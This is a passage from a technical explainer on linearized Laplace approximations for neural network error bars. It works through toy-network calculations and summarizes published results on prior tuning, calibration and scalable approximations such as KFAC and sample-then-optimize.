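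ReLU also makes the error bars jump, because some derivatives jump from zero to a nonzero value when a unit switches on. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) had this problem with larger networks in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, so they used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, for their linearized models instead.

### The same prediction as a Gaussian process

There is another way to get these error bars, without a distribution over weights. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel specify it, and the kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If the weights of the linearized model have a Gaussian prior, its outputs form a Gaussian process with kernel

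$$k(x,x') = J(x)\,S_0\,J(x')^\top$$

When the prior variance is the same for every weight, this kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) up to a constant factor. The NTK measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their Jacobians. Researchers first studied it in networks whose width grows toward infinity, where it stays constant during training. Khan and colleagues showed that it also appears in networks of ordinary size. They proved that the Laplace approximation with the GGN is exactly the posterior of a linear model with the Jacobians as its features, fitted to suitably transformed labels. Here the kernel is computed at the trained weights, and Immer and colleagues expect its features to represent the data better than features computed at random initial weights.

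For a network with one output, the variance at a new input is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,\bigl[k(X,X) + \Lambda^{-1}\bigr]^{-1} k(X,x)$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the amount that the data remove. In the toy network, $k(1,1)$ is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the noise variance, 1. The variance at the training point is therefore

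$$5 - \frac{5 \times 5}{5+1} = 5 - \frac{25}{6} = \frac{5}{6}$$

as before. At $x=3$, the prior variance is 45 and the training point removes 37.5, which leaves 7.5.

The data remove five-sixths of the variance at both 1 and 3. The Jacobians at these inputs point in the same direction, so the two inputs are perfectly correlated under the kernel. The error bars at 3 are wider only because the Jacobian there is three times as long. More generally, an input counts as familiar under this method if its Jacobian is close to a combination of the Jacobians in the training data, so an image can look very strange to a person and still count as familiar.

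In one experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten zeros and ones, using a variational relative of the Laplace method, and then computed the kernel for all ten digits. The zeros and ones formed a strong pattern in the kernel. The other digits correlated only slightly with them, and the predictions for those digits were not overconfident. This result is encouraging, but handwritten digits are an easy test.

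The two forms also require different amounts of computation. The weight version inverts a matrix with a row for every weight, and the Gaussian process version inverts one with a row for every training example. Both matrices are too big to invert for modern networks, so practical methods approximate them.

### Error bars between clusters of data

A good method should be less certain wherever data are missing, including in a gap between two groups of training points. Foong and colleagues tested this with a noisy sine wave observed in two separate clusters. They compared the linearized model with mean-field variational inference, a popular method that also fits a Gaussian to the posterior but treats the weights as independent. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but more exact sampling method, as a reference. The linearized model and the reference both had error bars that were narrow at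 the data and wider in the gap. The mean-field error bars were about as wide in the gap as at the data.

The independence assumption explains the failure. A network can fit both clusters and still vary between them only if its weights compensate for one another, as $a$ and $b$ do in the toy network. If the weights vary independently, any variation that widens the error bars in the gap also worsens the fit at the data. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested for the same problem with two clusters placed at random in five dimensions. Predictions from mean-field inference and from dropout, which randomly switches off units, were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

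Foong and colleagues also used nine standard regression datasets. Researchers usually choose test examples at random, so most of them lie close to training examples. For a harder test, Foong and colleagues sorted each dataset by one input variable, held out the middle third and trained on the rest, then repeated this for every variable. On seven datasets, the linearized and mean-field methods performed about equally well. The remaining two, on the energy efficiency of buildings and the condition of naval engines, separated them. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL, lower is better) for tanh networks with one hidden layer. For continuous outputs it can be negative:

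| Method | Energy, random test set | Energy, middle third | Naval, random test set | Naval, middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260.3 |
| Mean-field | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385.3 |
| Linearized | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |

The linearized model avoided the worst failures, but 15.7 is still a very poor score for a method that reached −6.40 on familiar data. Two methods with generally wider error bars scored better on the naval gaps, near −2.2, but did much worse on the random test set. The energy averages are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 60 for the first two methods. This evidence, which comes from small networks, suggests that linearized error bars widen in gaps where mean-field ones often don't, but they may not widen enough.

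Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern that year when they deleted part of a one-dimensional dataset. Where data were missing, their Gaussian process gave wider error bars than a Gaussian that ignores correlations between weights.

### From uncertain scores to probabilities

A classifier has to turn the Gaussian over scores into a probability. With two classes there is a single score $f$, and the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-f})$ converts it. If the score has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predictive probability is the average of the sigmoid over that Gaussian. This average has no exact formula. However, the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, known in this role as the probit function, and that curve does have an exact average. Scaling it to match the sigmoid's slope at zero gives

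$$p \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

MacKay's *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* calls this kind of averaging a "moderation" of the most probable classifier's outputs. For a score of $m=4$ with no variance, the probability is 0.98. With a variance of 25, the score is divided by about 3.3 and the probability falls to 0.77. A system that refers every case with more than a 5% chance of error would act on the first case and refer the second. At this score, it would start referring cases once the variance passes about 2.2.

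The formula can only pull probabilities toward 50%, so it can reduce overconfidence but makes underconfidence worse. With two classes, it never changes which class is more likely. With more classes, a common approach is to draw scores from the Gaussian, apply softmax to each draw and average the results, which can change the most likely class.

Khan and colleagues linearize the softmax as well as the network. This has the advantage of splitting the variance of a predicted label into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, which for two classes are $p(1-p)$ and $[p(1-p)]^2 v$. With $m=4$ and $v=25$, they are only 0.018 and 0.008, because the sigmoid is almost flat at a score of 4. The averaged probability of 0.77 implies a label variance of about 0.18, seven times their sum. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Khan and colleagues found much less epistemic than aleatoric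 uncertainty in a network with 68% accuracy. They concluded that the network was not flexible enough for the data, but the flat softmax may also have contributed.

### Why predictions must come from the linearized model

Once $\Sigma$ is available, we can make predictions either by drawing weights from the posterior and running the original network with them, or by using the linearized network. Foong and colleagues tried both and were surprised that the linearized version did much better, even though linearizing adds another approximation. On the energy data with a random test set, its NLL was 0.82, compared with 2.77 for draws run through the original network.

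The posterior describes which weights fit the data in the linearized model, and many of them don't fit it in the original network. In the toy network, for example, the weights $a=1.5$ and $b=1$ are quite plausible under the posterior because $2a+b$ is still 4, so the linearized model still predicts 2 at the training point. The original network multiplies the weights and predicts 1.5.

Immer and colleagues explain the problem with an example that has six training points. The label is 0 at −6, −4 and −2, and 1 at 2, 4 and 6. The model's score is $5\tanh(sx+t)$, where the slope $s$ and shift $t$ are learned and each has a standard Gaussian prior. Only positive slopes fit the data, and the true posterior, which they estimated from 100,000 samples, contains essentially no negative ones. But the Gaussian approximation is symmetric about its peak, so it extends as far below the peak as above it.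 Their setup implies a peak at a slope of about 0.41 and a standard deviation of about 0.58, so roughly a quarter of the Gaussian's draws have a negative slope.

A negative slope reverses the original model's predictions. With $s=-0.4$ and $t=0$, the original model gives the training point at 6 less than a 1% chance of its correct label, while the linearized model gives it about 99% for the same weights. At that point the tanh curve is almost flat around the trained slope, and the linearized model extends this flatness to every other slope. Averaging over draws gives sensible predictions with the linearized model, but with the original model it mixes right and reversed answers, which looks like severe underfitting. Immer and colleagues conclude that the error comes from inferring weights in one model and predicting with another, not from the posterior itself.

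They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, the usual design for images. The last column of the table is the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training:

| Source of predictions | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Posterior draws, original network | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
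| Posterior draws, linearized model | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Gaussian process version | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

With the same kind of posterior, accuracy is 21.7% when predictions are made with the original network and 81.4% when they are made with the linearized model. An earlier remedy artificially narrows the posterior so that draws stay close to the trained weights. This restored the original network's accuracy to 80.8%, but its AUROC was 0.783, slightly below the plain network's, so the narrowing may have removed useful uncertainty along with the harmful draws.

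The half-percentage-point gain in accuracy over the plain network is less meaningful. Averaging over draws can change the top class, but Immer and colleagues also chose the prior precision separately for each method, which could explain some of the difference. The benefit is clearer in recognizing unfamiliar images, where the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.843.

On each of eight smaller classification datasets, the linearized model had a lower NLL than the original network with posterior draws. Its NLL was lower than the plain network's on three datasets and higher on five. Most of these differences were small, but on a set of handwritten digits its NLL was 0.250, compared with 0.094 for the plain network. Refitting the posterior within the linearized model reduced this to 0.150. The refit helps partly because training rarely stops exactly at the posterior's peak. It takes too much computation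 for large networks.

Later regression tests mostly agree. Weber and colleagues fitted a small tanh network to a noisy sine wave and tuned the method in four ways. With the full covariance matrix, the linearized model had the lower NLL all four times. The largest gap was 0.85 against 4.30. With a covariance that ignored all correlations between weights, the linearized model had the lower NLL only twice, so the advantage of linearizing also depends on how the covariance is calculated.

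*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2025) instead linearizes each activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, around its average input as it passes a Gaussian through the network layer by layer. This takes a single pass without sampling and keeps more of the network's overall nonlinearity. However, the toy network's variance at $x=-1$ would still be zero, because ReLU has a slope of zero there.

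Linearizing doesn't ensure calibration either. On CIFAR-10, the linearized model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.084, worse than the plain network's 0.066. ECE ignores the direction of errors, so these figures don't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. ECE also means little by itself. The original network with posterior draws had an ECE of 0.095, not much worse than the linearized model's, but it misclassified almost four in five images.

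The Gaussian process version, which is also linearized, had by far the lowest ECE, at 0.017. Immer and colleagues attribute this to the covariance. Their Gaussian process kept all the correlations between weights but used only 3,200 training images, whereas the weight version used all the images but ignored correlations between layers. If they are right, much of the 0.084 came from the weight version's cruder covariance rather than from linearizing. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since the two versions also differed in the amount of data and the prior precision.

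## What sets the width of the error bars?

The width of a linearized model's error bars depends on the prior precision as well as the data. The prior precision is the inverse of the variance that the prior gives each weight, and we write it as $\lambda$ when it is the same for every weight. A higher $\lambda$ makes the error bars narrower.

Take a model with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, and noise variance 1. After $n$ training points at $x=1$, the variance of its output is $x^2/(n+\lambda)$:

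| Prior precision | One training point: variance at $x=1$ | One training point: variance at $x=10$ | 100 training points: variance at $x=1$ | 100 training points: variance at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 90.9 | 0.0100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 9.1 | 0.0091 | 0.91 |

With one training point, lowering $\lambda$ from 10 to 0.1 makes the variance ten times as large, near the data and far from them. With 100 points, the same change increases the variance by only about 10%.

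Large networks usually resemble the first case, because they have many weights and the data don't constrain every direction in weight space. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) shows that the posterior variance in each unconstrained direction is exactly $1/\lambda$.

The choice of prior precision $\lambda$ can change decisions. A classifier with a 5% referral threshold refers a case with a score of 4 once the variance of the score passes about 2.2. If a scan with that score has a Jacobian of length 1 that lies entirely in a direction the data don't constrain, the variance is $1/\lambda$. With the same trained network, the system therefore refers the scan at $\lambda = 0.4$, where the variance is 2.5, and acts on it at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the variance is 2.

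### Matching the errors on held-out data

The most direct way to choose $\lambda$ is to set aside some labeled examples, try several values and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on them. In regression, this fits the error bars to the size of the errors. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the squared errors on the held-out examples average 4. If the model has the same epistemic variance on all of them, the NLL is lowest when that variance is 3, because the total variance then equals the average squared error.

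Tuning this way uses up labeled data and requires new predictions for every candidate value. It is practical for one precision but not for many, because trying five values for each of 20 layers would mean testing about 95 trillion combinations. Daxberger and colleagues note that some researchers also tune on out-of-distribution data, which makes the result depend on which unfamiliar examples they pick.

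### Letting the training data choose

MacKay's method from 1992 needs no held-out data. It chooses the prior under which the training data were most probable. This probability, averaged over all the weights the prior allows, is the marginal likelihood, also called the model evidence. It is the denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule. The Laplace approximation gives

$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat{w}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\lambda\|\hat{w}\|^2 + \log\det\bigl(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}G\bigr)\Bigr]$$

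where $G$ is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) of the training data, without the prior. The first term measures fit. The second penalizes a high $\lambda$, since a narrow prior makes large weights implausible. The determinant penalizes a low $\lambda$, since a wide prior spreads its probability over many functions, most of which fit the data badly. If the weights stay fixed while $\lambda$ changes, the first term is constant and the choice depends on the other two.

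For the one-weight model, the marginal likelihood has an exact formula. Suppose the only training point is $x=1$, $y=2$. Before training, the model's prediction for $y$ has mean 0 and variance $1 + 1/\lambda$. The log marginal likelihood is −2.78 at $\lambda = 10$, where the prediction is concentrated closer to zero. It is −3.25 at $\lambda = 0.01$, where the prediction is spread from about −20 to 20 and so gives little probability to values near 2. The maximum is −2.11, at $\lambda = 1/3$.

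Because the formula is differentiable, gradient methods can tune many precisions at once. Researchers also use it to compare whole models, including models that differ in which layers they treat as uncertain. MacKay alternated between updating the prior and retraining the network, but retraining takes too much computation for large networks, so engineers often tune the prior just once, after training. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, on problems where a model's predictions and error bars determine which point to try next. Tuning the prior only once, after training, worked about as well as tuning it throughout training and took less computation.

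Neither held-out data nor the marginal likelihood clearly gives better predictions. Weber and colleagues compared tuning by marginal likelihood with tuning directly for NLL on their noisy sine wave. With the full covariance matrix, the linearized model's NLL was 0.85 when they tuned the prior precision by marginal likelihood and 1.44 when they tuned it for NLL. When they also tuned the noise variance, tuning for NLL did better, with a score of 0.51 against 0.90. Across four ways of calculating the covariance, each approach did better in four of the eight comparisons.

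Both approaches choose the prior after training, although a prior is supposed to describe what is plausible beforehand. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) avoids this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by adding small trainable matrices to its frozen weights. The method estimates the prior variance from the model's errors on the new task before fine-tuning. If the task requires large weight changes, two examples with similar gradients should tend to have errors in the same direction, and the estimate is based on the strength of this tendency. On the language model RoBERTa-large, this estimate gave a lower NLL and better calibration than the marginal likelihood did.

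### What modern training does to the marginal likelihood

The formula for the marginal likelihood assumes that $\hat{w}$ is a minimum of the training loss. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is rarely true of modern networks. Engineers train on small random batches and often stop when validation performance stops improving, rather than when the loss reaches a minimum.

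Many networks also have normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. If the weights feeding into such a layer double, the layer cancels the change, so the predictions stay the same. Halving these weights always lowers the weight decay penalty without affecting the fit, so the loss has no minimum. Their final size depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

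This distorts the error bars in two ways. First, the term $\lambda\|\hat{w}\|^2$ uses the wrong weights. If these are too large, the marginal likelihood favors a $\lambda$ that is too low, which makes the error bars too wide. In a small regression example, the error bars were wider than the standard deviation of the targets. Second, the error bars depend on the arbitrary size of the normalized weights. Doubling these weights doesn't change the network's predictions, but it halves the derivatives with respect to them, so under the same prior they contribute only a quarter as much prior variance to the output.

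Antorán and colleagues recommend two changes. The first keeps the Jacobians and curvature of the trained network, but evaluates the marginal likelihood at the weights that minimize the linearized model's loss instead of at the trained weights. The linearized model's loss is convex, so it has a well-defined minimum even when the network's loss has none. The algorithm alternates between fitting these weights and updating the prior precision, and it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

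The second change gives each normalized group of weights, usually each layer, its own precision. If a layer's weights double, its best precision falls to a quarter, which exactly cancels the effect of the smaller derivatives.

In the experiments, the methods compared had the same mean predictions and differed only in their variances, so differences in NLL reflect the error bars. The first three networks in the table have at most 46,000 weights, few enough to compute the curvature without further approximation. ResNet-50, an image classifier tested here on CIFAR-10, has 23 million. The U-Net reconstructs images, so its NLL can be negative.

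| Network | Trained weights, one precision | Trained weights, one per layer | Linearized optimum, one precision | Linearized optimum, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small ResNet | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50 with normalization | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalization | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

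The first change made the larger difference in most cases. Separate precisions helped the U-Net considerably, did nothing for the normalized ResNet-50 once the first change was in place, and made a small ResNet without normalization worse. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected predictions grew with more training, even without normalization layers, so training for longer didn't fix the original problem.

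Part of the improvement remains unexplained. A simplified version of the linearized model lowered the NLL of the two ResNet-50 networks further, to 0.109 and 0.096. The simplification is valid only for fully normalized networks, yet it also helped the ResNet-50 without normalization.

### Rescaling the error bars afterwards

A third option is to compute the error bars first and then multiply them by a constant. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, do this with a sampling method called NUQLS. It makes several copies of the linearized model, adds random noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to the trained weights of each, and trains every copy on the original data. The copies end up agreeing on the training data but can differ elsewhere, and their spread gives the uncertainty. For regression, under the method's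 assumptions, the variance is

$$v(x) = \gamma^2\bigl[k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}k(X,x)\bigr]$$

where $k$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and $X$ stands for the training inputs. Since $\gamma$ only multiplies the result, an engineer can train the copies once with a small $\gamma$ and then search for the factor that gives the lowest calibration error on held-out data. For continuous outputs, this error measures how far the share of true values inside the predicted intervals is from the stated share.

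Wilson and colleagues compared NUQLS with a linearized Laplace approximation. They also used held-out data to choose the Laplace version's noise and prior variance, from grids of ten values each. On a power-plant dataset, the two methods had almost identical typical prediction errors, but the NLL was −0.9 for NUQLS and 29.4 for the Laplace version, whose error bars must have been far too narrow. The Laplace version did slightly better than NUQLS on the energy dataset, so its failure on the power-plant data may be due more to the coarse grid than to the Laplace approximation.

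Rescaling can't widen the error bars where the calculated variance is zero. For the two-weight network of the previous section, with its one training point at $x=1$, the kernel values are $k(1,1)=5$, $k(1,3)=15$ and $k(3,3)=45$. The variance at $x=3$ is $\gamma^2(45 - 15^2/5) = 0$ for every $\gamma$. The Laplace version gave 7.5 there because it allowed for noise in the training point. In larger networks, the Jacobians at two different inputs are rarely exactly parallel, as they are here.

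For classification, Wilson and colleagues have only a rule of thumb, which is to choose the largest $\gamma$ for which the copies still fit the training data at least as well as the original network. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, going moderately above this limit seemed to improve detection of unfamiliar images but worsen calibration on familiar ones, so the best width may differ between the two purposes.

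### Size and ranking

All three methods tune the size of the error bars on data that usually resemble the training data. The inputs' Jacobians mainly determine which inputs get wider error bars than others. For example, Kristiadi and colleagues note that the standard deviation in ReLU networks grows linearly far from the data. Tuning doesn't change this pattern.

The prior precision $\lambda$ can still affect the ranking. Suppose a model has two weights and 100 training points that constrain only the first. Input A has the Jacobian $(10, 0)$ and input B has $(0, 1)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, their variances are 1.0 and 10, so B is more uncertain. At $\lambda = 10$, they are 0.91 and 0.1, so A is more uncertain. As the precision rises, the ranking depends less on which directions the data constrain and more on the length of the Jacobian. Multiplying all variances by $\gamma^2$ preserves their order,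 but it can change the order of a classifier's averaged probabilities, which also depend on the scores.

Tuning the error bars on scans from a hospital's old machine doesn't check whether they are right for scans from a new one, and temperature scaling has the same limitation. Whether the error bars widen enough on the new scans depends on how those scans change the Jacobians.

### The same function with different weights

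The two-weight network $f(x) = b\cdot\text{ReLU}(ax)$ computes $2x$ for positive $x$ both with $a=1$ and $b=2$ and with $a=4$ and $b=0.5$. With the same noise and a prior variance of 1 around the trained weights, the second pair of weights gives a variance of 0.94 instead of 0.83 at $x=1$, and 8.5 instead of 7.5 at $x=3$. The width of the error bars therefore depends on which of many equivalent settings training reached.

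Roy and colleagues show that linearizing removes this dependence only for infinitesimally small changes to the weights. Their alternative takes many small random steps through weight space, while the linearized Laplace approximation corresponds to taking a single step. The many-step version fitted the data better in their experiments, but it requires repeatedly recalculating the curvature.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that the Laplace marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the parameterization if it is derived consistently. This is compatible with the example above, because a change of coordinates also transforms the prior, while the example applies the same prior to two different settings of the weights.

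### Priors on functions

*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) places a Gaussian process prior on the network's outputs. This lets engineers express knowledge such as the seasonal rise and fall of carbon dioxide levels, which would be hard to express as a prior on individual weights. Training penalizes departures from the prior at a set of chosen inputs, called context points. The method then linearizes the network and restricts the prior to functions that the Jacobians can represent. Unlike the methods above, it can't simply be applied to an already trained network, because the prior changes the training.

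On carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the mean squared error was 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the standard linearized Laplace approximation and 35.7 for a Gaussian process alone. But the Gaussian process had the best log-likelihood of the three, because the neural networks underestimated the noise. Their error bars were too narrow even though they captured the function's shape better.

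Engineers can also use the context points to specify where the model should be uncertain. In a test with pictures of clothing, Cinquin and colleagues used a single uncertainty threshold to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The threshold classified 99.4% of the images correctly when the context points were handwritten Japanese characters and 79.7% when they were random, about the same as the standard Laplace approximation's 80.1%. The method's advantage in this test depended on the context points, which engineers have to choose before they know what unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

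## How is the calculation made affordable for large networks?

The usual version of ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, has 25.6 million weights. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At 4 bytes each, they take up 2.6 petabytes. The work of inverting a matrix grows with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting one this size would take about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would need more than six months.

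The Gaussian process version needs an even larger matrix, with a row for every training output. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and the network outputs 1,000 scores for each, so the matrix would have 1.28 billion rows and take up about 6.6 exabytes.

Even the Jacobian for a single photograph would fill about 100 gigabytes, so practical methods compute products with it instead of storing it. The product $Jv$ is the rate at which the outputs change when all the weights move together in direction $v$, and software can compute it in one modified forward pass. One backward pass gives a product with the transpose, $J^\top u$. Together, these give the product of the curvature matrix with any vector without storing that matrix. A full inverse would still need millions of such products, so every practical method also discards some information.

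### Dropping correlations between weights

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. The diagonal has one number per weight, which takes about 100 megabytes for ResNet-50. Inverting it means dividing 1 by each number.

The two-weight network from the earlier sections illustrates the effect on the error bars. Its inverse covariance has 5 and 2 on the diagonal, so the approximate variances of the weights are 1/5 and 1/2. At the training point, where the Jacobian is $(2, 1)$, the approximation raises the output variance from 0.83 to 1.3. An input with the Jacobian $(1, -2)$ would behave differently. This Jacobian is perpendicular to the training Jacobian, so the training point doesn't constrain the output there. (The toy network has no such input, but larger networks can.) The variance should be 5, but the diagonal approximation gives 2.2. The error bars are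 therefore too wide at the familiar input and too narrow at the unfamiliar one.

Weber and colleagues compared covariances on their noisy sine wave, tuning each in four ways. For the linearized model, the diagonal covariance had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (NLL) than the full matrix in one case, 0.77 against 0.85. In the other three, its NLL was between 2.1 and 2.6, while the full matrix's was between 0.5 and 1.4.

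Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps correlations within each layer and drops those between layers. ResNet-50's final layer has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so it has about two million weights. The exact curvature matrix for this layer alone would take up 17 terabytes. The derivative for each weight is the signal entering the weight multiplied by the gradient coming back from its output. KFAC stores the average products of pairs of signals in a matrix $A$ with 2,048 rows, and the average products of pairs of gradients in a matrix $B$ with 1,000 rows. Together they take up 21 megabytes. The layer's approximate curvature is the Kronecker product $A \otimes B$, which contains every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $B$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes B^{-1}$, so the computer only has to invert the two small matrices.

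KFAC replaces an average of products with a product of averages, which can be inaccurate. Suppose a weight receives a signal of 2 and a gradient of 0 on one training example, and a signal of 0 and a gradient of 2 on another. Its derivative is the product of the two, which is zero both times, so the data don't constrain the weight. But the average squared signal and the average squared gradient are both 2. KFAC multiplies these averages to get a curvature of 4, which makes the weight's error bars too narrow.

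*Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) uses a refinement of KFAC called EKFAC. It keeps the directions that KFAC finds in each layer but measures the curvature along each one from the data. In the example above, it would correctly give zero.

### Keeping a few weights or directions

Another way to save memory is to treat most weights as known. A subnetwork method might keep the full covariance of 10,000 weights, which takes 400 megabytes, and fix the rest at their trained values. Daxberger and colleagues motivate this approach by noting that engineers can often remove many of a network's weights without losing accuracy. The most common choice is to keep only the final layer's weights uncertain.

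Fixing a weight treats it as known exactly, so with the same prior it can only narrow the error bars. How much they narrow depends on which weights are fixed. At the toy network's training point, the variance is 0.80 if only $a$ is uncertain and 0.50 if only $b$ is.

We can also choose directions in weight space, each a combination of many weights. The Lanczos algorithm uses only matrix-vector products to find the directions with the highest curvature, which are the ones the data constrain most. Low-rank methods record the curvature along these directions and keep the prior variance in all others. On the sine wave, Weber and colleagues' low-rank version had an NLL better than the full matrix's or within 0.1 of it under all four ways of tuning.

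Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, look for the same high-curvature directions but do the opposite with the rest. Their method lets the weights vary only within this small "active subspace" and fixes them in every other direction. The toy network illustrates the difference:

| Method | Variance at the training point, Jacobian (2, 1) | Variance at an unfamiliar input, Jacobian (1, −2) |
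|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 0.83 | 5 |
| Diagonal or KFAC | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Only $a$ uncertain | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Only $b$ uncertain | 0.50 | 2 |
| Low rank, one direction | 0.83 | 5 |
| Active subspace, one direction | 0.83 | 0 |

KFAC matches the diagonal here because each layer has only one weight.

An active subspace contains the directions with the least uncertainty, and their variance shrinks further with more data. Edeling and Coveney added directions until their 90% intervals covered 90% of a held-out calibration set. On a wavy test function, this took 31 directions with 50 training points and 43 with 1,000. On a dataset of concrete strengths, with a network of about a million weights, even 50 directions covered only about 60%. They then replaced the summed training loss with the average loss, which gives the whole dataset roughly the weight of a single observation. With this change,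 two directions were enough for the test function and three for the concrete dataset.

A drawback of using the average loss is that the intervals on the wavy function stayed essentially the same when the training set grew from 50 points to 1,000, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data. The coverage test may also be too strict for the standard posterior, because the intervals seem to leave out the noise in the observations. With 1,000 points and the standard posterior, linearized intervals meant to cover 95% of the calibration data covered about 40%, which would be very unlikely if they included the known noise. Correct error bars for the underlying function should be narrower than the scatter of noisy observations around it.

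Edeling and Coveney's largest network has 1.6 million weights and generates molecules as strings of characters. To save time, they estimated the curvature from 2,000 of its 1.25 million training strings. With fixed weights, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. With the average loss, the number of valid molecules fell to 6,863 for one active direction and 4,435 for three. With the standard posterior, it stayed close to 8,692.

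### Shrinking the kernel

A Nyström approximation can also shrink the calculation in the Gaussian process version. It picks a small set of training examples and describes every other input by its kernel values with them. ELLA, introduced by Deng, Zhou and Zhu in 2022, uses this to replace an input's millions of derivatives with a short list of features, and they applied it to models as large as vision transformers. With 100 features, the matrix to invert has only 100 rows. However, if an input's Jacobian is perpendicular to those of all the chosen examples, its features are all zero, and so is its estimated epistemic uncertainty.

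VaLLA, a 2023 method from Ortega and colleagues, uses a variational sparse Gaussian process. It also summarizes the training data with a small set of points, but it starts from the exact prior variance $k(x,x)$ of a new input and subtracts only the variance that these points account for. The unfamiliar input in the table would therefore keep its variance of 5. An optimizer adjusts the summary using small batches of data, which takes time. When Wilson and colleagues compared methods on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, VaLLA took 1,583 seconds, about six times as long as training the network.

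A later method, the fixed-mean Gaussian process (FMGP), sets the mean of a sparse Gaussian process to the network's outputs and learns only the variances. It doesn't need the network's Jacobians, so it isn't strictly a linearized model.

### Drawing samples by solving a training problem

We can estimate the spread of predictions from a modest number of weight settings drawn from the posterior, without computing $\Sigma$. The difficulty is that the usual way to draw them starts from $\Sigma$. Sample-then-optimize gets around this by turning each draw into a training problem with random targets. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models with application to linearised Laplace*, adapted it to large networks. One draw takes four steps:

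1. Draw a random list of weights $\theta_0$ from a Gaussian with the prior's covariance $S_0$, centered on zero.
2. For each training example, draw random noise $\varepsilon_n$ with covariance $\Lambda_n^{-1}$, where $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.
3. Find the $z$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (J_n z - \varepsilon_n)^\top \Lambda_n (J_n z - \varepsilon_n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta_0)^\top S_0^{-1}(z-\theta_0)$$

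4. Add $z$ to the trained weights.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$z = \Sigma\Bigl(S_0^{-1}\theta_0 + \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n \varepsilon_n\Bigr)$$

The two random terms in the brackets have covariances $S_0^{-1}$ and $\sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n$, which add up to $\Sigma^{-1}$. The covariance of $z$ is therefore $\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma = \Sigma$, so $z$ has exactly the right distribution. In the one-weight model of the previous section, with one training point at $x=1$ and a prior precision of 1, the solution is the average of $\varepsilon$ and $\theta_0$. Each has variance 1, so their average has variance 0.5, which matches the posterior variance.

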